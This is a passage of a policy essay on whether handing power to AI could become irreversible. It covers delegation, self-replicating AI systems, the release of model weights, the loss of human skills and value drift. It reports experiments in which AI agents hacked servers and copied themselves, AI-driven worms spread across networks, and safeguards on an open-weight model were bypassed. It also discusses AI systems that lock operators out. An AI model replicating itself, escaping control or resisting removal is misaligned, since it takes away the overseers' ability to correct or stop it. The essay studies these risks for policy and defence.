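Bentham's Bulldog thinks the worry about irreversibility is one-sided. He doesn't think it is obviously safer to leave power with humans, who may later pass it to AI, than to give it to AI systems that may later pass it back, and he notes that humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He has a point, because bad human rulers don't hand over power to better ones either. However, human rulers die, and they have always depended on officials and soldiers who could desert them. AI systems need not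 have either weakness. A human dictator with an automated army would still die but would no longer depend on people who could desert, so replacing soldiers with machines can make a government nearly irremovable even when a human still gives the orders.

Good AI systems could also fail to return power for more ordinary reasons. People might not want it back. Their institutions might still exist formally, but with nobody left who had ever made a hard decision in them. The better the AI systems performed, the more a parallel human administration would seem like a waste of money, and the less likely people would be to discover that they could no longer govern.

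### What contracts and laws can undo

Whether people can take a decision back depends on why they gave it up, as well as on who wants it back. Some examples:

| Delegation | What people need in order to undo it | Whether contract or law is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers | Buyers who still know the market, or a second AI system | Yes, a contract with a right to leave |
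| Every firm in a country lets AI systems choose its investments | A rule that binds all of them at once, and people who can do the work | Yes, a law, unless foreign rivals take the business |
| A parliament lets AI systems draft its statutes | Lawyers who can follow the statutes already in force | Only while such lawyers exist |
| An army lets an AI system direct its drones | Commanders who can keep up with an enemy that also delegates | No, rivals would have to agree to do the same |
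| A company lets an AI system guard its network and design the next AI system | A way to stop the system that it cannot block | No, once the system could resist |

The first two are reversible for different actors. A single firm that restores human oversight may lose its customers, so the step can be irreversible for that firm by the earlier definition. A legislature can reverse it for the whole industry, because a rule that slows every firm equally puts none at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps. The more value is lost under a rule, the more companies gain by evading it, for instance by employing a human to approve whatever the AI system recommends. Countries that allow full delegation may also grow richer and stronger than those that don't.

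The parliament still has the legal power to reverse the step, but it can't use that power effectively. Members can vote to write their own laws again, but if the tax code has grown so long that only an AI system can keep it consistent, they will need that system to tell them what they are amending. According to Chin and colleagues, people in control must set a goal and have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in their way. A statute can quickly restore the right to decide, but it can't restore the working loop or the capacity. Even with its old lawyers still in place, the parliament could have lost the ability to write its own laws if the law had grown too complicated for any group of lawyers to manage.

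A drafter could therefore permit most delegations, provided a competent alternative stays in use. For example, a bank might have to let its staff make one loan decision in twenty, chosen at random, using records they can read without the AI system. This would cost money every year, and each bank would be tempted to skimp, so the requirement would have to apply to all of them. This approach would not work for the last row of the table, because staff who can do the job are no use if the system can lock them out. There, the moratorium would have to apply before the trust-handoff, while the system is still too weak or too confined to refuse.

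## Self-replicating AI systems and released model weights

An AI system that guards its own network could resist removal by locking its operators out. If it also copied itself to machines elsewhere, regaining control of the network would not be enough to stop it. Self-replication therefore seems to be the clearest case of an irreversible step.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines self-replication as an AI agent setting up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, the code that lets the model act, and the software that runs them both.

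To keep going without human help, such a system would need four things:

- **Its weights.** A system whose developer keeps the weights private would have to steal them, while anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model. The files may run to hundreds of gigabytes, and experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving so much data across a monitored company network would attract attention.
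- **Computing power.** It could rent this or take over other people's machines.
- **Money.** It would need this to rent anything, and it might also have to pass a bank's identity checks.
- **Resistance to removal.** Its copies would have to survive restarts, software updates and people trying to delete them.

Some agents could replicate without copying large files. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that text files of about 50 kilobytes define agents such as OpenClaw. Such an agent could copy those files almost anywhere, but each copy would still need a model to run on. A company that supplied the model could cut off the copies' access to it.

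### What the evaluations have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the skills that self-replication requires. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining weights and computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded on them more than 60% of the time. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running.

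RepliBench tests each skill separately and in simplified conditions. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could both break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both copied another company's model because they had no access to their own weights. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs.

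In a longer trial, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. But the targets were easy, because each server had one simple flaw and no further defences.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, around an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics chip (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had given common security flaws. After a week, it had copied itself to 62% of the machines on average. They did not design it to hide, and nobody was trying to remove it.

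In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether household devices could host a self-replicating AI system. They tested a worm on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up by the end of 2026.

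The software executive Gregory Kurtzer wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". His reasons, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, include that the testers told the programs to spread and left the target machines without passwords. The researchers concede much of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that they call the results an upper bound and say that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist. GLM-5.2 was also spreading a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than copying itself, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report.

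These experiments partly address an objection in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). That review rated two studies from 2025, found that their results conflicted, and reported a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. AI agents can now do those tasks in sequence against weak targets. But whether replication is irreversible depends mostly on whether copies could survive for months while people hunted them, and none of the three experiments tested this.

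### The arithmetic of recall

A simple model shows why the number of copies matters so much. Suppose each running copy makes new copies at rate $b$, and defenders remove it at rate $d$. Let $x$ be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either defenders remove the copy before it multiplies, or it becomes two copies whose descendants must all disappear:

$$x = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,x^2$$

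The solutions are $x = 1$ and $x = d/b$. If defenders remove copies at least as fast as they multiply, every lineage (a copy together with its descendants) dies out. If $b$ is greater than $d$, one lineage dies out with probability $d/b$, and $N$ independent lineages all die out with probability

$$\left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^N$$

Suppose copies multiply only slightly faster than defenders remove them, with $b = 1.1$ and $d = 1$. If an operator loses one copy, its lineage has a 91% chance of dying out. If the operator loses 10 copies, the chance that all their lineages die out is about 39%, and for 100 copies it is under 0.01%. These figures assume that nobody changes the rates.

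Changing them would require acting quickly. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double within days. If it doubled every three days when nobody was removing it, defenders would have to remove each copy within about 4.3 days, on average, to make the population shrink. People often take much longer to install a security update. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya worms had been available for months before either worm struck.

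The formula assumes that the copies' fates are independent, but coordinated removal would link them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that defenders find a single measure that disables every copy at once. The chance of eliminating all 100 lineages then rises from under 0.01% to about 30%, and it would be about the same for a million lineages. Such a measure worked against older worms because each relied on a fixed set of flaws that people could patch. It would be harder to find for the worm built by Guan and colleagues, which works out a new attack for each machine.

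The formula also assumes that copies never run out of new machines. Suppose instead that copies pick targets at random from 1,000 vulnerable machines, and an attempt fails if the machine already has a copy. With the same rates, the number of copies would settle at around 91, where copying and removal balance. A population this small would eventually die out by chance, but the expected time until that happens grows exponentially with the number of vulnerable machines, so with millions of them, chance could not be relied on to eliminate the copies.

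Defenders can exploit the same limit by protecting machines before copies reach them. With $b = 1.1$ and $d = 1$, making just over 9% of the machines immune pushes the copying rate below the removal rate, and every lineage then dies out. If copies multiplied three times as fast as defenders removed them, about 67% of the machines would have to be immune.

Finally, the formula keeps $b$ constant, but copies might get better at copying. When small models in Zhou and Freeman's experiments left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

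### Cleaning up after a worm

The Conficker worm shows that self-replicating software can take years to remove, even after defenders have defeated its makers. It began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw it used. In 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers took control of the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, and the worm's makers later abandoned it. Yet Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover. They also found that national centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

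Whether Conficker was irreversible depends on what people wanted to restore. The coalition fairly quickly stopped the worm's makers from using the infected machines, but some machines were still infected six years later. Some internet providers may have thought that a neutralised worm wasn't worth removing, so the slow clean-up is weak evidence about how hard people would work against a dangerous one.

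An AI replicator could be harder to neutralise than the Conficker worm, which depended on outside instructions that defenders could intercept. A worm that carries its own model can choose its actions without such instructions.

But even a replicator that people could neither remove nor neutralise might not matter much. The Kimwolf network had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. Zhou and Freeman calculated that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined computing power equal to only about 40 H100s (data-centre AI chips), 华尔街见闻 reports. When they ran such a model across 15 television boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, or a page and a half of text in about 43 minutes.

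Slow copies could still do harm. NotPetya, which used no AI, caused more than $10 billion in damage. A replicator that reached data centres would also run far faster than one on television boxes. But a weak replicator that spread everywhere would be a lasting nuisance, much as Conficker was, and humans would still be in charge of their future.

Replication matters more for succession when it is combined with other steps. Suppose the AI system that runs the power grid in the earlier example has copies elsewhere that can break back in. To take the grid back, the operator would have to defend its control room against the copies as well as train new human staff. Replication can therefore make an earlier delegation harder, or perhaps impossible, to reverse, even if it does no harm by itself.

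### Publishing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't recall the copies, but these copies do nothing until somebody runs them. They can last without multiplying, because a file on a disconnected hard drive is almost impossible to find. The developer can delete its download page, but that doesn't remove the copies people already have.

Developers who publish a model's weights also lose control over its safeguards. AISI explains that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that developers can't patch weaknesses in a model they no longer host. An AI system trying to replicate itself can also download published weights. In a few of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent worked out that the weights it was supposed to copy were public and downloaded them instead.

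Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, which weakens the usual reply that old weights lose importance as better models appear. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found similar abilities in a Chinese open-weight model and could bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

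A developer could argue from this that publication changes only the timing. If a model's weights would help attackers do an extra £200 million of damage a year, and somebody else will publish an equally capable model in five months, publishing now adds only about £83 million of damage. Waiting would still have some value, because defenders can use the time. They used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

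This argument works for one developer but not for a moratorium. If a rule stops everyone from publishing equally capable weights, no rival will release them five months later, so the full £200 million a year is at stake. Weights that are already public would matter for longer if the moratorium also stopped developers from building better models, since no new model would overtake them.

Old weights may also remain useful for longer than the models' rankings suggest, because a model that can look things up can learn about new targets without new weights. The worm that Guan and colleagues built read security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model had finished training.

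### Replication as a red line

Scientists have proposed autonomous replication as a red line for years. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 called for strict safety and control measures, though not a ban, on systems designed to copy or improve themselves in ways that could make them multiply or advance rapidly. In March 2024, a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao went further in a statement agreed in Beijing. Under their definition, an AI system crosses the line if it can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The definition covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability that the AI builds.

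AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as an ability that required stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from its list of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so the ability no longer holds up a release. In the same period, models went from rarely completing the replication task to completing it most of the time against easy targets.

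If the line is the ability to self-replicate, as in the Beijing statement, at least one published model may already have crossed it. Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself to a poorly protected server without human help, and nobody can withdraw its weights. Whether this crosses the line depends on how well protected the server must be, which the statement does not specify.

A red line against unsupervised copying would forbid some routine engineering. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested agents by asking them to keep an AI service running as demand changed, which can involve starting more copies of the model. An operator could delete those copies in minutes. The worm experiments were also reversible, because the researchers ran them in closed networks and could wipe every machine.

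Self-replication becomes irreversible when copies spread to places where people can't erase them. A rule could forbid running a system that can copy itself on any network unless the network's owner can list every machine the system can reach and erase them all without the system's help. This would permit automatic scaling inside a data centre and research on isolated networks. It would also forbid giving such a system open access to the internet, which many useful agents need, so the rule would be restrictive unless it applied only to systems that had shown in a demanding test that they could replicate. Any rule would come too late once weights were published, so a developer would have to run that test before release.

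## Loss of human skills and infrastructure

To take work back from an AI system, people need the skills to do it and equipment they can use without that system. Erasing every copy of the system would not put people back in charge of a power grid if nobody remembered how to run one. Both the skills and the equipment can disappear without anyone deciding to get rid of them. For example, a ministry might stop hiring trainees or a factory might stop making a part, and the loss could go unnoticed for years.

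### What documents leave out

Writing everything down before the experts leave often fails to preserve their skills, because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice and contact and which documents don't fully capture. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea to the study of science, observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can ride a bicycle but couldn't write instructions that would teach a child to do it.

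The sociologist Harry Collins found the same in physics laboratories (*The TEA Set*, 1974). In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Staff learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by hiring someone who had worked in one. A person who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

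Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a detail that people working from the articles had missed. They had a circuit diagram and a heavy capacitor, which they naturally put on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and the laser didn't work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, so they built one too. The diagram didn't show the length of the wire, and people didn't understand that it mattered.

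Experts could also insist on things that didn't matter. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one group found impossibly difficult. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Scientists withheld some information deliberately because their laboratories were competing. One told Collins that he always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Fuller instructions would have helped, so the study's results partly reflect secrecy. But even when a later article provided scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, one American laboratory began by phoning the authors, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

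### Uninventing the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Physics textbooks will survive, but the judgement of weapons designers will be lost when they die unless they train successors. If all design work stopped for about two generations, a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them rather than simply copy the old ones.

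Their evidence came from history and from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, recounts that the first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos had room for 43 people, including the secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because turning known physics into a working device was much harder than the physicists had expected. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the device from a spy, but according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original effort. The Soviets also had to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war, which weakens the comparison.

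MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument. Anyone starting again would know that the task was possible, could draw on related skills from civilian industry, and might settle for a cruder weapon. Nautilus describes the "Nth Country Experiment", in which an American weapons laboratory tested in the 1960s how far outsiders could get. The laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design on paper, but the experiment didn't require anyone to build it.

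Tacit knowledge makes reversal harder but not impossible, an effect MacKenzie and Spinardi compare to friction. Supporters of nuclear disarmament would welcome this effect because it makes weapons harder to rebuild. It is a danger for a moratorium on AI succession, because after two generations without practice, people would find it just as hard to take back work they had given to machines.

### Skills that came back and skills that did not

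In the 1980s, the United States made a classified material called Fogbank for a submarine-launched warhead. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wanted to refurbish those warheads, it no longer knew how to make the material. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), quoted by Fox News, said NNSA had kept few records and almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. According to GAO, NNSA spent $69 million on the problem, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

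The agency recovered the skill with the help of old records, money and a strong reason to persist. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the same GAO report as evidence of terrible management rather than missing expertise. The two explanations could both be right, since GAO criticized the agency for failing to carry out its plan for this risk. Either way, a government that can absorb a year's delay and a $69 million cost should count this loss as reversible.

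British submarine building took longer to recover. Shipbuilders had designed the previous class of nuclear submarine in the 1980s, and the contract for its successor, the Astute class, came only in 1997. Schank, LaCroix and colleagues at RAND reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience*. According to RAND's summary, both the ministry and the private sector had "greatly underestimated" the impact of the gap. By late 2009, the programme was almost five years late and about £1.35 billion over budget. A change in how the ministry bought submarines also contributed.

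Britain recovered this skill too, partly because an American submarine builder, Electric Boat, sent experienced people to help. It had such people because the United States had kept designing submarines. An article from the Naval Submarine League recommends documenting past lessons as a first step against such losses, and the laser study suggests why documentation isn't enough. After a handover to AI, there may be no experienced ally to help. If every country gave submarine design to AI systems in the same decade, the step could be irreversible for all of them, even though any one country could have reversed it if the others had kept the skill.

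Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age, leaving its people with no outsiders to learn from for thousands of years. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argued that over roughly 8,000 years they lost a series of valuable skills, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets and fishing spears, and that they had not regained them by the time Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century.

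Henrich explained the losses with a model in which every learner copies the most skilled person available. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, by an average of $\alpha$, but results vary with a spread of $\beta$, and a lucky or gifted few do better. In a group of $N$ learners, average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577)$$

A larger group is more likely to produce an exceptional learner for the next generation to copy. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, as it might be for a simple skill, a group of more than about 83 learners will keep the skill or improve it. If $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, as it might be for a complex skill, the group needs about 1,670. A group of 500 would keep the simple skill and slowly lose the complex one, even if everyone tried to learn from the best. *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, stresses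 that the same way of learning produces both results.

Critics dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read suggested in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology may have been adequate for their circumstances, so they may not have needed what they gave up. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the model ties culture to population size only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Defenders replied that the critics had ignored research linking population size to innovation. The dispute is unsettled, so Henrich's formula is not a sound basis for deciding how many human experts a country must keep. But it suggests that if a country kept only a token reserve of experts, the routine parts of a job could survive while the hardest ones were lost.

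### What AI has done to skills so far

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. If other jobs follow this pattern, people may keep the physical routine but lose the judgement, which would matter more if they had to take work back from AI.

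Research on how AI affects experts has concentrated on colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could turn into bowel cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that points out possible growths. The Hospitalist reports that researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Their study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

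That is a large drop in a short time, perhaps suspiciously so. The study looked back at existing records, and the doctors' patients or workload might also have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats before-and-after comparisons like this one as a reason to form a hypothesis, not as a demonstration.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After they stopped using it, the share was 36.3%, not significantly different from the share before AI. Among experienced doctors, the share hardly changed. The trial could have missed a modest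 loss, since three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors were merely out of practice, which is easy to reverse. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution and needs more research.

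People who learn a job with AI from the start, unlike experienced doctors who adopt it later, may never acquire the job's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam they took unaided. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which developers with access to AI ended up with less mastery of an unfamiliar software library than those without it.

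*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI with 26 who programmed without it. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those with AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group. The students without AI had also spent about 50% longer on the work, which may explain part of the difference.

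AI's effect on people's skills depends on which part of the work they leave to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI system coached them. Their skill rose by almost one standard deviation on most measures. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial with 54 participants, in which those who used AI inside a programming workbench, where they ran and debugged their own code, learned more than those who used an ordinary chatbot.

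None of these trials followed people for years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, which reviews several such experiments, cautions that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. The experiments do show that good work with AI is poor evidence of what someone could do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people playing a logic puzzle performed better with AI than without it. A government that wants to know whether its staff could take work back from AI would have to test them without it.

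### When the last teachers retire

A profession can lose its ability to recover long before its last member retires. In a hypothetical profession with 40,000 members, 1,000 people start each year and 1,000 retire after a 40-year career. Newcomers train for their first five years and can teach others once they have ten years' experience. Employers then stop taking trainees because AI does most of the work, though everyone already in the profession stays and keeps in practice.

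| Years since the last intake | Members left | Able to teach | Able to teach a full five-year course before retiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 35 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first ten years, the number of people able to teach does not fall, because younger members gain experience as fast as older ones retire, so anyone tracking only that number would see no problem.

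If each teacher can take four trainees, a government that changes its mind by year 25 can rebuild the whole profession with a single five-year course. In year 34, only 1,000 teachers could finish teaching a course before retiring. They would train 4,000 people, who would need more experience before they could teach, and full recovery would take about 25 years. From year 35, no teacher could finish a course unless some put off retirement, so people would have to rediscover the skills from documents, as the unsuccessful laser builders tried to do.

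The table's figures are optimistic if AI does all the work and nobody keeps in practice. If people can teach for only ten years after they last did the job, the last five-year course has to start by year 5. By year 10 nobody can teach, although 30,000 members have yet to retire.

Poor training also takes time to show. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that employers would not expect a junior developer whose learning suffered in 2025 to do senior work until 2030–2035. By then, several more cohorts of juniors would have learned the same way.

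The supply of trainees in computing is already falling. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard that October. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. These figures do not show that anyone has lost any ability, and many programmers never take such a degree. In the model, a permanent 18% drop in intake would still leave 32,800 members after 40 years.

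Training no new people for a profession is far more dangerous than training a few. An intake of 100 a year instead of 1,000 would maintain a workforce of 4,000 people, who could rebuild the profession to full size in about 15 years. A moratorium could therefore allow the first redundancies and let AI take over most of a job, as long as some people kept entering it and doing real work.

### Plant, parts and suppliers

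Skilled people also need equipment that works without AI. A water company's engineers might remember how to run its network by hand but be unable to do it because the company has scrapped the manual valves.

Equipment, like teachers, can run out without anyone noticing. If the company has 300 spare manual controllers and uses 20 a year, it won't notice a shortage until 15 years after the manufacturer stops making them. Early in that period, it could probably pay the manufacturer to restart production. Later, the tools may be gone, and a new supplier would have to work from drawings. Once the people who understood the drawings have left, engineers would have to design a controller from scratch.

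A manual fallback also depends on several things at once, which might include trained staff, working controls, spare parts, a telephone network and suppliers who can deliver without AI. If each independently has a 90% chance of being available, there is only a 59% chance that all five will be. Some may also depend on one another. For example, the factory that makes the controllers needs electricity, and the power company needs controllers, so if AI runs both, people might have to take back control of both at the same time.

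Building new facilities is slow even for organisations that never stopped building them. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) covers 28 large construction projects, with a combined cost of more than $30 billion, at the agency that had to relearn how to make Fogbank. Between 2023 and June 2025, total cost overruns on the projects with approved budgets and schedules rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and total delays from 9 years to 30. A country trying to rebuild its infrastructure after decades of AI control would probably do worse.

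Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means unmaking a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings. Human control of a water network depends on a similar system, and keeping the engineers but closing the parts factory and the training college would preserve very little of it. A water company could test whether the system still works by switching off the AI for a week each year and running everything manually. The test would be expensive and somewhat risky, and the companies least able to operate without AI would have the strongest reasons to ask for an exemption.

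### The case for letting skills go

Most skills aren't worth this much effort to preserve. Few people today can make a stone axe or navigate by the stars, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Reserves are also expensive. If AI does a job for a tenth of what people cost, keeping a tenth of the old workforce in reserve roughly doubles the cost. A moratorium that protected every profession would waste a great deal of money and many people's working lives.

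People can also recover a skill after everyone who had it has died. MacKenzie notes that some archaeologists believe they have recaptured the art of shaping flint, long after it died out in industrial societies. Nobody can be sure that they do it as Stone Age people did, but that seldom matters in practice, because a new method can achieve the same result, such as restoring a water supply.

AI might make skills easier to preserve. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and writing down their tacit knowledge so that AI agents could use it. An AI system with a camera could also record things that experts never think to mention. A video of a working laser, for example, would have shown where the capacitor was.

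This is a good reason to start recording experts now, but I don't expect recordings to replace them. Developers can write down only what they can put into words, and a video doesn't show which of its details matter. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy didn't work and the group gave up. The records and any AI tutor would also have to work without the system that people were trying to remove.

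The skills worth protecting are those that people would need to take back control and survive in the meantime, such as running power and water systems, producing food and medicine, writing laws and checking what AI systems do. Some of these are hard to maintain without using them. A pilot can practise in a simulator, but officials learn to govern largely by making decisions with real consequences, so they would need to keep some real authority.

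A reserve would also need recruits. Students are already turning away from computer science, even though people still do much of the work. It would be harder to persuade them to spend ten years mastering a job that a machine does better, in case their country someday wants people to do it again.

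## Changing what people value

A change in values could stop a country from taking decisions back from AI even if it kept the skilled workers, spare parts and legal right to do so, because its people would no longer want to. Delegation, self-replication and lost skills differ in that they take away the means of going back.

The earlier definition of an irreversible step may not cover changes in what people value, since people whose values have changed could restore the earlier state but choose not to. A drafter could count the wish to go back as a requirement for reversal, but then most successful reforms would be irreversible too. Hardly anyone in countries where women vote wants to undo that, and few people would hold this against the reform. People who have learned something can look exactly like people who have been manipulated, because both are content with the result.

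### When contentment is poor evidence

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people unknowingly form to fit what they can get. He thought they undermined the utilitarian idea that a policy is good if it satisfies people's wants. If wants could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and the idea couldn't help a government choose between policies. The fox would also have been better off with the grapes, even though he doesn't miss them.

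People who lost their say in government might similarly come to find politics tedious. Most would then say they didn't want that say back, whether or not losing it was bad for them. This weakens the case for trying a handover that people could easily undo. In the two-period example, people who had grown fond of a bad successor would keep it, so handing over at once would be worth only 4 by their original values, while waiting would be worth 8.

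The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem in 2014 with the idea of a transformative experience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an experience can transform people epistemically, by teaching them something they could not learn without it, such as what durian tastes like. It can also transform them personally, by changing what they care about most. Becoming a parent may do both. A couple can't know beforehand what it will be like, and afterward they judge the decision by values that parenthood gave them. Life under an AI successor would probably do both too, so people could not assess it properly in advance or fully trust their judgment of it later.

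Such a change can be gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance, having coffee together or going to dinner doesn't transform anyone, but together such steps can. Someone might likewise ask an AI system to correct her emails, then to advise her on a quarrel, then to tell her how to vote. None of these steps is big enough to make her ask whether she wants to become the person she is turning into.

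### Drift and lock-in

Value drift is a change in values that nobody chooses. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be revised. Drift can lose values that people would have wanted to keep, while lock-in can preserve their mistakes.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how well-behaved AI could gradually change people's values. Some people in the model are selfish, and others cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. An AI system that refuses to cheat on its user's behalf makes the user's promises credible, so more people cooperate. But selfish people gain more from this, and the share of cooperators falls until nobody wants the moral AI. Cooperators can survive in a version of the model where people are allowed to refuse to deal with one another.

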